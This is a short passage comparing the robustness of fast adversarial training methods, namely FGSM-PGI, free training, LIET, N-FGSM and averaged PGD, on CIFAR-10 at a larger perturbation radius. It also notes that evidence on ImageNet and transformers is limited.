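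The methods differ even more at a larger radius. At a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, with the 18-layer network, FGSM-PGI and free training both ended with almost no robustness. LIET scored 25.22%, about the same as averaged PGD training at 25.09%, and N-FGSM scored 22.50%. FGSM-PGI's place near the top of the benchmark therefore depends on using a radius of 8.

Recent evidence on larger images is more limited. The ImageNet-100 experiment in *SORA* and the ImageNet networks that Awad and colleagues produced with free training do not show whether LIET can match averaged PGD training on full-size photographs or in a transformer.
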